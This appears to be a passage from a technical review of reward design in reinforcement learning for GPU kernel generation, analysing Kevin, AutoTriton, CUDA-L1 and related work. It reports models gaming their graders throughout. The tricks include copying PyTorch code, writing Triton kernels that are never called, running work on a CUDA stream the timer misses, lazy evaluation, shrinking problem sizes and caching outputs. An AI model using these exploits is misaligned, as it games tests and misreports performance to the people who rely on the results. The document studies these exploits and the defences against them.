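Text rules remove the reward for copying, but they don't help the model write a correct kernel. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct and the harness catches every hack, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain nothing but zeros, and GRPO learns nothing from them. At a 5% chance the share is 44%, and at 20% it is 3%. (This treats the answers as independent. In practice the hard tasks will produce most of the empty groups.)

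Baronio and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model hacked the reward during training and failed to learn. They moved to QwQ-32B because they wanted a model that would earn some reward legitimately, for correctness and speed, from the start. The stronger model's legitimate kernels give the algorithm something to reinforce and compete with any hack that gets past the rules.

Groups without a signal can be common even when a model does reasonably well. *PAPO* (2026) studied training with right-or-wrong rewards and found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B was learning. That share includes groups in which every answer is right. Kevin's speed term provides a signal in most all-correct groups, because correct kernels rarely run at exactly the same speed, but it provides none when all 16 samples fail.

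### QwQ-32B leaves the convolution in PyTorch

The stronger model used a less obvious exploit. On Level 2 tasks, QwQ-32B sometimes wrote a real kernel that fused operations needing little compute, like ReLU and max, but left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

Suppose the convolution takes 90% of the reference's runtime and the new kernel halves the time for everything else. The total falls to 95%, for a speedup of 1.05 and a score of 1.35. A model that rewrites the whole task in CUDA and reaches 0.6 times PyTorch's speed scores 0.9. The partial kernel scores 50% more with much less risk, but its speedup would be only 1.11 even if the other operations took no time.

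A model can gain speed by rewriting the convolution itself, as one of the team's test tasks shows. The task combines a 3D convolution with three operations that need little compute, and Kevin fused all four into a single kernel. The first version had a speedup of 1.06. The second didn't compile, the third fell to 0.61, and the fourth reached 1.19. On the seventh turn, Kevin fixed the size of the convolution's filter at compile time, which let the compiler unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93.

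Baronio and colleagues responded with a stricter rule that gives zero reward to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator. It's debatable whether partial fusion is a hack, because KernelBench's original prompt permits it and a user who only wants a faster program might be happy with a 5% improvement. But Kevin's prompt forbids torch.nn except for parameters, containers and initialisation, so using a PyTorch convolution layer breaks the instructions.

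The same kind of ban proved too broad in a later project. *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model developed largely by an AI agent. In a first trial, the model hid PyTorch calls behind a nominal Triton wrapper, so the agent banned such delegation on every task. That ban also rejected valid KernelBench solutions with real speedups, so the agent kept it only for tasks that require all computation to happen in the generated kernel. This is probably the right principle, but it requires each task to specify how much the model must replace.

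### Honest code can contain the banned words

A rule that searches for strings can reject legitimate kernels. Comments in GPU code often contain the word "pass", for example to describe a softmax kernel that finds the maximum in a "first pass" and sums the exponentials in a second. A plain search for "try" would also match "entry" and "geometry". The team doesn't say whether its search ignored comments or matched whole words, or how many legitimate kernels it rejected.

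The check can't have banned every use of torch.nn, since the fused convolution kernel described above uses it for its base class, its parameters and their initialisation. It presumably made the same exceptions as the prompt.

A false rejection does more harm than a missed reward. If an honest kernel with a speedup of 1.5 gets zero because a comment contains the word "pass", and one other answer in its group earns a reward, the rejected kernel's advantage is −0.26, and training pushes the model away from a good kernel. The model can easily learn to leave "pass" out of its comments, but also to write hacks without the banned words. PyTorch offers many of the same operations outside torch.nn, and Python's @ symbol is enough to multiply two matrices, so a list of banned strings has to cover each of these routes.

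*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a more precise check for a project on Huawei's Ascend chips. The check parses the program into a syntax tree, which leaves out comments, and traces which functions the main method calls. That method may call only the generated kernel and a short list of helpers that allocate or reshape memory. The check rejects heavy PyTorch operations and kernels that the program defines but never calls. Because it uses an approved list, it also rejects unfamiliar ways of calling PyTorch that a list of banned words would miss, though it can also reject a harmless helper that its designers forgot to include.

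### Leftover output in GPU memory

The team found a fault in KernelBench's harness that no text rule would have caught. The harness ran the reference implementation just before the generated kernel, and the kernel's output could end up in the memory that had held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass the correctness test, because the rest of the memory already held the right answer.

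Baronio and colleagues don't explain how the memory came to be shared, but PyTorch's memory management is the likely reason. *PyTorch* (2019) explains that the library caches GPU memory and reuses freed blocks for later allocations, because returning memory to the system can stall the program. A kernel that allocates an uninitialised block therefore gets whatever data was last stored there. Allocating uninitialised memory is normal in honest code, including Kevin's fused convolution kernel, and does no harm as long as the kernel writes every value.

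The fault let a kernel score higher by computing only part of the output. A kernel that computes the full output at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed scores 1.1. If a mistake makes it compute only half the output in half the time, its measured speedup is 1.6 and its score is 1.9. An ordinary indexing mistake can cause this, so the reward could reinforce the exploit even if the model never reasoned about the harness. In the extreme case, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also observed, the kernel does nothing.

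The team fixed this by running the generated kernel before the reference. Changing the reward formula wouldn't have worked, because the harness recorded $C = 1$ for both complete and incomplete kernels, and no choice of weights can separate two programs with the same recorded result. In the new order, an incomplete kernel fails the correctness test and gets zero, while correct kernels keep their reward. If the harness runs several trials, the memory may still hold the reference's answer from an earlier trial, but that answer will be wrong for new random inputs unless the task's output barely depends on its input.

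### A caught hack and an honest failure score the same

Kevin's reward is also zero for a kernel that doesn't compile or gives wrong results, so it doesn't distinguish a failed attempt to write a convolution kernel from a detected copy of PyTorch code.

The effect of a zero reward on training depends on the other answers in the group. If one honest kernel succeeds and the other 15 answers get zero, each of the 15 has an advantage of −0.26, and the algorithm discourages copies and failed attempts equally. If all 16 get zero, the group produces no update, so copying can persist on tasks the model can't solve unless what it learns from easier tasks carries over. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model might have limited this problem, but the team set it to 0 to let Kevin change freely.

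A designer could instead give detected hacks a reward of −1. In the group with ten copies and six honest failures, each copy would then have an advantage of −0.77 and each failure 1.29. This teaches the model not to copy, but it also reinforces the failures regardless of their content and increases the penalty for legitimate kernels wrongly flagged as hacks.

Yang and colleagues get the same ordering with small positive rewards. A caught exploit gets 0, code that fails to compile gets 0.05, and code that compiles but gives wrong output gets 0.2. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, if a group contains only exploits and failed compilations, the 0.05 gap between them has the same effect as a gap of 1. The drawback is that code gets partial credit for merely compiling, which the Kevin team had tried and dropped.

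In Kevin's multi-turn training, a turn's reward includes discounted scores from later turns, so a turn that copies PyTorch code could still be rewarded if the text rules set only its own score to zero. If the first turn were a copy and the second a genuine kernel with a speedup of 1.5, the first would receive 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. That is more than the 0.6 for a genuine first attempt that ran at 0.3 times PyTorch's speed and was followed only by failures.

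## July 2025: AutoTriton rewards correct Triton code and ignores speed

Kevin's reward encouraged copying PyTorch code because PyTorch is fast and speed earned reward. The reward for AutoTriton, a model released in July 2025, ignores speed. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Harbin Institute of Technology and other institutions built AutoTriton from Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for programming. In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it the first model dedicated to Triton programming that uses reinforcement learning.

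Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 14,102 examples of Triton code with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of this code, and PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, generated the rest, which a language model then made readable. The team kept only code whose output matched the PyTorch original. The second stage used GRPO on 6,302 tasks. Because the PyTorch reference is enough to check an answer, the team could include harder tasks for which it had no Triton solution.

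The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the code counts as Triton and passes the tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the general formula, AutoTriton sets the correctness bonus to 1 and $g(s)$ to 0 at every speed, and it gives no partial credit. The validity check $V$ tests whether the program is written in Triton. Li and colleagues describe it as a rule-based check against the Triton language specification, but when they analyse its effect they look for one string, "@triton.jit", which is placed above a function to have Triton compile it for the GPU.

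### What the model gains and loses without a speed term

Timing exploits earn nothing extra under this reward. The fake ReLU kernel from 2026 would earn 1, like any other correct answer. It also couldn't raise the group's mean reward enough to make training push the model away from genuine kernels, because all correct answers in a group have the same advantage.

Ignoring speed also keeps timing noise out of the reward. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct and equally fast, but their measured runtimes differ by about 1%. If the reward included speed, GRPO would scale these differences up into advantages of normal size, and training would reinforce whichever answers happened to be timed as faster. AutoTriton's reward is 1 for all 16, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the model.

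The drawback is that the model also doesn't change if one of the 16 kernels is three times faster than the others. In the earlier example with eight wrong kernels, seven correct ones at half PyTorch's speed and one correct one at 1.5 times its speed, Kevin's formula gives the fast kernel an advantage of 2.58 and each slow one 0.65. AutoTriton's formula gives all eight correct kernels an advantage of exactly 1. If a plain, slow kernel is easier to get right than a carefully tuned one, this reward will tend to favour the plain one.

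Exploits that wrongly pass the correctness test still receive the full reward of 1. For example, a kernel can return the reference's output left over in memory. A program that does all its computation in PyTorch also receives 1 if it satisfies the Triton rule.

### What the Triton rule changed

To measure the rule's effect, Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without it, so that passing the tests was enough to earn the reward. They then counted the generated programs that lacked the "@triton.jit" marker, using the 100 tasks in KernelBench Level 1 and the 166 in TritonBench-T, a set based on PyTorch's own functions.

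| Model | KernelBench Level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder before any training | 10 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO without the rule | 25 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the rule | 6 | 5 |

Fine-tuning had taught the model to write Triton almost every time, and GRPO without the rule undid much of that. In that run, a plain PyTorch program and a real Triton kernel both earned 1 if they passed the tests. The PyTorch program is far more likely to pass, which is enough for training to drift towards it.

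With the rule, the counts are about the same before and after GRPO, so the rule seems to have prevented the drift, as the team intended.

The ablation has a serious weakness, though, because its count relies on the same marker as the reward. The count shows that the model learned to include the marker, but a program can include it without using Triton for anything. The rule reduced the number of Level 1 programs without the marker by 19, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of those 19 were replaced by working kernels, or how correct or fast the kernels were in the run without the rule.

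### Two programs that satisfy the rule

Li and colleagues describe two ways models got around the rule, and illustrate both with a task that applies a convolution, then ReLU, then adds a bias. In one answer, a working Triton kernel handles ReLU and the bias, while PyTorch does the convolution, the part that takes the most computation. In the other, PyTorch does all three operations, and the program defines a function marked "@triton.jit" that contains only "pass" and that the program never calls.

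Kevin's ban on PyTorch operators was aimed at both kinds of program. When testing on KernelBench, the AutoTriton team asked the model to optimise the program with "custom Triton kernels". An empty function that never runs clearly isn't one, but the prompt doesn't forbid PyTorch for some of the operations, so whether the partial kernel counts as cheating is again debatable.

Both programs earn 1, the same as a program that does everything in Triton. This might look harmless, since the exploit has no higher reward than the honest answer. But the three approaches don't have the same chance of passing the tests, and GRPO responds to that. Here is a made-up group of 16 answers to the convolution task:

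| Approach | Answers | Correct | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three operations in Triton | 10 | 2 | −0.48 |
| ReLU and bias in Triton, convolution in PyTorch | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Kernel defined but never called | 2 | 2 | 1.13 |

The two full Triton programs that work each have an advantage of 1.13, the same as the fakes, but the eight that fail each have an advantage of −0.88. On balance, training discourages attempts to write the whole task in Triton and encourages fakes, which can't fail.

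Li and colleagues write that such low-quality code was "highly prevalent" in all the models they evaluated, so AutoTriton's reward didn't create the problem. It may have made it worse, since *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later found that AutoTriton failed to do the real work in Triton more often than its base model did. In their review of earlier research, Li and colleagues also credit GRPO with helping to eliminate reward hacking, which seems to conflict with their own results.

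### Skipping fine-tuning made the hacking worse

The team also applied GRPO directly to Seed-Coder, without the fine-tuning stage. The training reward still rose noticeably, as if the model were learning to write Triton. But when Li and colleagues looked at the answers, most defined a Triton kernel, never called it, and did the computation in ordinary PyTorch.

This fits the Kevin team's explanation that models hack when honest success is too rare. Before any training, Seed-Coder got 10% of Level 1 tasks and 3.6% of TritonBench-T tasks right. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 29% and 34.9%. If each answer has a 3.6% chance of being correct, about 56% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer at all, and an uncalled kernel in such a group would be the only answer with a reward. At 34.9%, almost every group contains a correct answer. (As before, this treats the answers as independent.)

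AutoTriton's comparison is better controlled than Kevin's because the base model and the reward stayed the same, but it doesn't show why fine-tuning helped. The fine-tuned model was better at writing kernels, but it had also just been trained to imitate thousands of programs that passed the tests using Triton, so it may have been less likely to try anything else. Li and colleagues publish no count of hacked answers for the run without fine-tuning, so the size of the difference in hacking is unknown.

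### More correct kernels, but no more very fast ones

Li and colleagues tested the model before and after GRPO on all three levels of KernelBench and on both parts of TritonBench. The other part, TritonBench-G, has 184 real-world kernels from GitHub, and there the model competes with existing Triton code instead of PyTorch. Each cell gives the result after fine-tuning only, then the result after GRPO:

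| Tasks | Correct | Faster than the reference | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench Level 1 | 29% → 36% | 10% → 10% | 4% → 6% |
| KernelBench Level 2 | 27% → 45% | 8% → 17% | 3% → 0% |
| KernelBench Level 3 | 6% → 20% | 2% → 10% | 2% → 4% |
| TritonBench-G | 14.1% → 15.8% | 4.9% → 7.6% | 1.1% → 2.2% |
| TritonBench-T | 34.9% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 17.0% | 7.8% → 6.0% |

Level 2 had the largest gain in correctness, and its share of kernels faster than PyTorch doubled. The number more than twice as fast as PyTorch fell from three in 100 tasks to zero, but such a small drop could easily be chance, and the share of these kernels rose on three of the five sets.

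Across all 600 tasks, GRPO raised the number of correct answers from 143 to 185 and the number faster than the reference from 53 to about 74, but the number more than twice as fast went from 23 to 22. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that ignores speed. The increase in answers faster than the reference came mostly from the larger number of correct answers, because the share of correct answers that beat the reference only rose from 37% to 40%.

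The Level 2 speedups are also suspiciously close to 1. When Li and colleagues gave each model ten tries per task, AutoTriton solved 88% of Level 2 with a median speedup of 1.01. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far larger model that also wrote in Triton for this test, solved 74% with a median speedup of 1.28. A program would get a speedup of about 1.01 if PyTorch ran nearly all of the computation. The audit by Woo and colleagues supports this explanation, since AutoTriton's Level 2 correctness in ten tries fell from 94% to 1% once the core operations had to run in Triton. Most of the improvement from 27% to 45% therefore probably didn't come from writing better kernels.

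It is hard to say how much ignoring speed hurt AutoTriton's results, because the weak Triton rule hurt them too. Woo and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with another 8-billion-parameter model, using a stricter validity check throughout. With ten tries per task on Level 1, a reward for correctness alone produced correct kernels for 70% of tasks, kernels faster than PyTorch for 35%, and kernels more than twice as fast for 12%. A reward for speedup alone, capped at 2, gave 65%, 33% and 15%. The differences are small, and *TritonRL* (2026), the conference version of the paper, acknowledges that each result comes from a single training run. But the results suggest that, at least on single operations, ignoring speed was a smaller problem than accepting an empty function as a kernel.

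### A runtime reward would not catch an uncalled kernel

Li and colleagues suggest that rewards based on runtime might counter low-quality code, but leave them for future work. They name the lack of performance feedback as the main limitation of their training.

A speed term would help with some of this. It would pay more for a fast kernel than for a slow one, and it would give the model a reason to keep improving on tasks it already solves. But it wouldn't expose the kernel that the program never calls. PyTorch does all the work in that program, so it runs at about 1.0 times the reference's speed, which looks like a respectable result. The following table compares AutoTriton's reward with Kevin's formula, leaving out Kevin's text rules:

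| Program | Speedup | AutoTriton's reward | Kevin's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations in Triton, slow | 0.7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Kernel defined but never called | 1.0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| ReLU and bias in Triton, convolution in PyTorch | 1.05 | 1 | 1.35 |
| All operations in Triton, fast | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |

The slow kernel in the top row is typical of AutoTriton, whose median speedup on Level 1 was 0.69. Under AutoTriton's reward, it scores the same as the fake. Adding the speed term puts the fake 0.3 ahead, so the proposed remedy would strengthen the incentive for this exploit in a model that usually writes slow kernels. Only the honest kernel in the bottom row scores higher than both shortcuts, and AutoTriton rarely wrote one like it. On Level 1, only 10 of its 36 correct answers were faster than PyTorch.

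A speed term also rewards the partial kernel, as it did in Kevin's training. *Dr. Kernel* later warned in its abstract of models that "prioritize trivial correctness over meaningful speedup".

A designer could reward only speedups well above 1, for example above 1.2. An uncalled kernel would then receive no reward, but neither would most of the genuine kernels that a model of this size can write, so training would often have nothing to reinforce. A threshold of exactly 1 would be worse, because measurement noise would determine whether an uncalled kernel was rewarded.

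Any formula based on correctness and runtime would give a real kernel that matches PyTorch's speed the same reward as the fake, so the harness has to check whether the program calls its kernel. The partial kernel would pass that check, so the harness also has to check what the kernel computes.

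## July to November 2025: CUDA-L1 rewards speedup and meets timing exploits

A team called DeepReinforce announced CUDA-L1 in the same month as AutoTriton. AutoTriton's reward ignored speed, while the last stage of CUDA-L1's training rewarded only speedup. The team first reported that CUDA-L1's code ran almost 18 times as fast as PyTorch on average, and later lowered the figure to about 3. Between the two reports, it changed its timing code because many of the generated programs did their work where the timer didn't measure it.

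### Three stages of training

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, started from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model with 671 billion parameters. (They are a separate group from the AutoTriton team, though both papers have a first author named Li.)

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, tried to write faster code for each of KernelBench's 250 tasks. Each model had up to 20 attempts per task and stopped after two successes. This produced 2,105 working programs for the training set.

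CUDA-L1 counted a program as a success if it finished within 1,000 times the reference's runtime and matched the reference's output on 1,000 random inputs. The team found KernelBench's five inputs too few but doesn't report how many programs passed with five inputs but failed with 1,000.

In the second stage, the model wrote its own programs, and the team trained it only on those that succeeded. This amounts to a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, much like AutoTriton's, but without GRPO's comparison against the group. A successful program always makes the model more likely to write similar code, even if every other attempt also succeeded, and a failed one has no effect. Li and colleagues found this more stable than subtracting a baseline from the reward. They suspect this is because a significant share of attempts still fail at this stage, and training the model away from those failures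 could destabilise it.

The third stage, "contrastive" reinforcement learning, is the first to target speed. The prompt contains several earlier kernels for the task with their measured speedups. The model has to compare them, explain why some are faster, and then write a better one. The harness scores the new kernel, GRPO updates the model, and the kernel joins the pool of examples for later prompts. The sampling favours fast kernels but takes them from different speed ranges so that the model can compare them.

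A false score can therefore spread an exploit in two ways. GRPO reinforces the program that received the score, and later prompts can include that program as an example of fast code. Once every answer in a group uses the exploit, GRPO stops reinforcing it, but the exploit remains in the pool.

The team tested the contribution of each stage on the same 250 tasks:

| Training | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Tasks at least 1% faster than PyTorch |
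|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 175 |
| Stages 1 and 2, then ordinary GRPO | 2.41 | 1.33 | 207 |
| All three stages | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 |

Most of the improvement in the last stage came from rewarding speed, since ordinary GRPO without examples in the prompt already reached a mean of 2.41. The choice of examples also matters, since picking them at random gave a mean of 2.14, lower than using none. It isn't obvious why the second stage more than tripled the number of tasks on which the model's code ran faster than PyTorch, since its reward ignored speed and the number of tasks solved only rose from 240 to 247. Because the first stage drew its training data from all 250 tasks, none of these figures measures how the model does on new ones.

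### How CUDA-L1 measures speedup

Before any smoothing, the reward in the third stage is

$$R = C\,s, \qquad s = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{kernel}}}$$

This is Kevin's formula without the correctness bonus. A correct kernel that runs at a tenth of PyTorch's speed earns 0.1, hardly more than a failed one, and a program that just calls PyTorch earns 1.

The harness also did not require solutions to contain a custom kernel. The team's showcase solution to the diagonal matrix task is a single line of PyTorch with no CUDA code, and it achieved a speedup of 64. Kevin's harness would have scored it 0. After the first stage, the speedup was exactly 1.00 at both the median and the 75th percentile, so at least a quarter of the solutions matched PyTorch's speed to within rounding. New kernels rarely do that, so many of these solutions probably still relied on PyTorch for most of their computation.

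The team put a lot of effort into measuring $s$ precisely, because the same kernel's run time on NVIDIA's A100 could vary considerably and this noise would go straight into the reward. Each evaluation ran on its own GPU. In every round, the harness ran both the reference and the kernel in random order, because whichever runs second benefits from a warmed-up chip. It repeated this for 30 minutes per kernel, enough for between tens of thousands and a million rounds. Scoring one group of 16 answers therefore took eight GPU-hours.

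The harness then divided the measured speedups into seven buckets and averaged each one. If the variance between the seven averages exceeded 0.005, it discarded the evaluation. Otherwise the reward was the median of the seven averages. This limit is much stricter for fast kernels, because a variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 7% of the speedup for a kernel that matches PyTorch's speed but only 0.7% for one that is 10 times as fast.

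Next, the harness rounded the result to two decimals, always towards 1, so 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00. Kernels within 1% of PyTorch's speed therefore all receive exactly 1.00, which deals with the noise that AutoTriton avoided by ignoring speed.

Finally, the harness retested any kernel whose speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous best. It ran the second test on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%.

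These precautions guard against random error but don't catch a kernel that distorts the timing in the same way on every run. Its false speedup is consistent across the seven buckets, doesn't depend on the order of the runs, and appears again on a second A100.

### Work on a stream that the timer ignores

The most common exploit did this. KernelBench measured runtime by placing start and end markers on the main CUDA stream (a queue of GPU work) and taking the time between them. Some generated programs created another stream and ran their computation there. The main stream then had almost nothing to do, so the GPU reached the end marker while the real work was still running.

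A task might take 2 milliseconds in both PyTorch and the generated program, but the generated program runs the work on a second stream. If submitting the work takes 0.04 milliseconds, the harness records only that time and calculates a speedup of 50. After the end marker, the harness waits for the whole GPU to finish before comparing the outputs, so the answer is complete and correct by then.

$C = 1$ is accurate here, and the program may well contain a real custom kernel. All of the false reward comes from $s$. Li and colleagues found the exploit in 82 of the 250 generated solutions and reported a resulting overall speedup of 18. If that is a mean, and the other 168 solutions averaged around 1.5, the 82 averaged about 52.

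CUDA-L1 reports that prompt engineering alone couldn't solve this problem, and it changes the harness so that the main stream waits for every other stream before the end marker. In the example, the recorded time rises to at least 2 milliseconds and the speedup falls to 1 or slightly less. The published code loops over a list of the program's streams, so the fix works only if that list is complete.

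Banning extra streams would have been simpler, but it would also have rejected legitimate code. Two independent operations can finish sooner by overlapping on separate streams, and the team counts stream management among the ten techniques its model used most. But one of the paper's examples of good optimisation, under "asynchronous execution", moves the entire computation to a custom stream and returns while it "continues in background", which is the exploit under the original timer. With the corrected timer, moving all the work to another stream gains nothing by itself, so the harness doesn't have to judge why the code uses another stream.

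### Postponed work, smaller problems and cached answers

DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) estimates that over 30% of generated programs contained some kind of attempt at reward hacking. It describes two exploits besides the one involving streams, and the paper adds another that GitHub users found.

In the lazy evaluation exploit, the program returns an object that looks like a result but has only stored the inputs. The calculation starts when the correctness test reads the values, after timing has ended. As with the stream exploit, the output is correct but the measured speedup is false. To fix this, the team checks before the timer stops that the returned object is an ordinary PyTorch tensor, is on the right device and has memory allocated to it.

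Other generated programs replaced quantities that the task fixes, such as the batch size and matrix dimensions, with smaller numbers. Multiplying two square matrices of half the width takes an eighth of the arithmetic, so the measured speedup can be large. Li and colleagues don't explain how this code passed the output comparison.

The last exploit cached results. The program stored each output with the memory address of its input and returned that output again if a new input had the same address, which can happen because PyTorch reuses freed memory. The old output is normally wrong for the new input, but the test allows small differences, and in a few cases it was close enough to pass. Unlike the stream exploit, this one requires a false $C$ as well as a false $s$. Raising the number of test inputs to 1,000 makes the exploit harder, except on tasks whose output barely changes with the input.

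| Exploit | Is the output correct? | What it inflates | Specific repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on another stream | Yes | Speedup | Timer waits for all streams |
| Lazy evaluation | Yes | Speedup | Check for a finished, ordinary tensor |
| Smaller problem size | Not explained | Speedup | Prompt rule only |
| Cached result | Usually not | Correctness and speedup | Prompt rule only |

For the last two exploits, the only specific repairs in the paper are two prompt lines telling the model to keep the task's parameters unchanged and not to cache or reuse earlier results. Given what the team says about prompts and the stream exploit, this is weak protection. A prompt rule can only make the model try an exploit less often. The reward for the exploit stays the same, and GRPO reinforces a successful exploit most strongly when it is rare.

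### Timing from outside the program

A harness can also avoid the stream exploit by measuring time without relying on markers inside the GPU's queues. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) does this. Its 31 tasks are based on real changes to Triton code in PyTorch and in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. The generated kernel replaces the original inside the framework. A separate process then sends requests to the running system and measures how long it takes to produce the first token and each later one.

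They illustrate the problem with a kernel that launches its work on a side stream. A timer on the default stream records little more than the time taken to launch the work, and a later correctness check passes. With the external client, work on any stream, thread or process counts towards the response time if it finishes before the response, and corrupts the answer if it finishes too late. The client also runs outside the kernel's process, so the kernel can't tamper with it.

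The argument from the design is convincing, but Huang and colleagues don't count how many models tried the exploit or failed because of it. They similarly argue that cached results should soon cause errors when thousands of later calculations depend on them.

Their results also show how much isolated tests can miss. Across five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43% of the solutions passed all the unit tests, but only 19% also preserved the language model's accuracy and kept both response times at most 2% above the original. In one case, a kernel added its numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. The deviations were too small to fail any unit test, but they built up over many layers and thousands of generated tokens until the model got more maths problems wrong.

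However, response time would make a poor training reward. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the total time and becomes twice as fast, the whole system speeds up by only 2.6%. The measurements varied by about 1% between runs, so small improvements would often be too small to detect. This test is probably more useful for checking a finished kernel than for scoring every attempt.

### Smoothing the reward

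Since the team expected further exploits, it also limited how much any one of them could earn. It standardises the reward and then clips it:

$$r_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}(r_{\text{normalized}}, -k, k), \qquad k = 1.5$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. DeepReinforce describes them as rolling statistics that it updates every 100 iterations.

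The explanation for $k$ doesn't match the formula. The paper justifies 1.5 by saying that a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch is already significant, and the blog post calls it "the maximum reasonable speedup". But the formula clips $r_{\text{normalized}}$, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Clipping therefore begins at a speedup of $\mu + 1.5\sigma$, which would equal 1.5 only by coincidence.

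The difference matters because exploits raise both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose honest kernels have a mean speedup of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, every exploit has a measured speedup of 52, and the statistics cover all of them:

| Share of kernels using the exploit | Mean | Standard deviation | Clipping starts at a speedup of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
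| 5% | 4.0 | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| 32.8% | 18.1 | 23.7 | 53.6 |

The limit rises as the exploit becomes more common. In the bottom row, which uses the share of stream exploits that the team found, the limit is above 52 and nothing is clipped. The size of the false speedup hardly affects this. If a share $p$ of the kernels earns one high reward and the rest earn one low reward, the high reward is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is less than 1.5 whenever $p$ exceeds about 31%. Smoothing therefore works best against an exploit that has only just appeared, although it would still clip the largest false speedups in a common one, because real exploits vary in size.

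Smoothing has a side effect at the lower end too. In the top row, every speedup below 0.75 becomes −1.5. A correct kernel at half of PyTorch's speed would then earn the same as one that doesn't compile. (If failures are common, they raise $\sigma$ and this happens less.)

The paper also describes smoothing the rewards before GRPO's standard normalisation within each group, which can cancel the effect of the smoothing. If 15 of 16 answers to a hard task fail and one exploit succeeds, smoothing narrows the gap between the exploit's reward and the failures', but the size of that gap cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ with or without smoothing.

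This is an inference from the equations and their order in the text, and the team's software may work differently. The paper does not state the group size, so the 16 is assumed from the earlier examples. If clipping came after the normalisation within the group, it would limit the advantage to 1.5.

Smoothing does help when honest kernels succeed in the same group, for the same reason as any other cap.

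### A language model checks suspicious kernels

The other general defence is a validity check by a language model. When a kernel's reward jumps, DeepSeek-R1 searches the code for signs of an exploit. Its prompt includes the three most similar cases retrieved from a database of known hacks. DeepReinforce says the database holds over 500 patterns and improves detection accuracy by 25%.

Even so, the team puts the checker's detection accuracy at only "over 60%". If this means the share of hacks that DeepSeek-R1 catches, up to four in ten still get their reward. The team doesn't report how often the checker wrongly flags legitimate kernels. These probably include some of the best ones, because a sudden jump in speed triggers the check. An exploit that yields only a small speedup, such as slightly reducing the batch size, may never trigger it.

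If a caught exploit earns 0, whether 60% detection is enough to discourage exploits depends on the other 15 answers in the group. When those are honest kernels with equal speed, an exploit has an advantage of 3.87 if it gets through and −3.87 if it is caught. The average at 60% detection is −0.77, so training discourages the exploit. When the other 15 answers all fail, an exploit that gets through still has an advantage of 3.87, but a caught one leaves the group with 16 zeros and no update. The average is then 1.55, so training encourages the exploit. For the same reason as in Kevin's early runs, an unreliable checker discourages exploits on tasks the model can already solve but not on hard ones.

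This may be less of a problem for CUDA-L1 than for smaller models. After two stages of training, it already had a working program for 247 of the 250 tasks.

### The headline speedup falls from 18 to 3

The early abstract of *CUDA-L1*, which is still on the paper's Hugging Face page, gave mean speedups of 17.7 on the A100 and 17.8 on the H100. Later versions have much lower figures:

| GPU | Early abstract | Later abstract | Later detailed results |
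|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| H100 | 17.8 | 2.39 | 3.85 |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.37 | 2.38 |

The abstract of *CUDA-L1* for the ICLR 2026 conference also gives 3.85 for the H100.

The documented explanation for the drop is partial. On the Hugging Face page, a user who had tested the kernels independently listed several faults, including timing without proper synchronisation on extra streams, cached results that passed the correctness test, and weak baselines. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronisation and added stronger baselines. The paper's figure for the stream exploit is 18, close to the original 17.7, so that exploit probably accounts for most of the drop. But neither the paper nor the reply shows how much each fault contributed.

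The same user picked five kernels at random, corrected the faults, removed features that PyTorch already offers, and found speedups below 1.5. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the revised median of 1.42. One such feature, CUDA Graphs, records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it with very little launch overhead. In the team's own breakdown of an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, the generated code had a speedup of 3.42, but without CUDA Graphs, no combination of its other optimisations exceeded 1.00.

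CUDA Graphs do make the program run faster, so whether using them is cheating is a matter of opinion. But if only the model's solutions use them, the speedup doesn't show that the model writes better kernels. When the team added CUDA Graphs to the references as well, the median speedup on the A100 fell to 1.20, while the mean stayed at 2.81. Of the 229 solutions, 147 were still at least 1% faster than the references.

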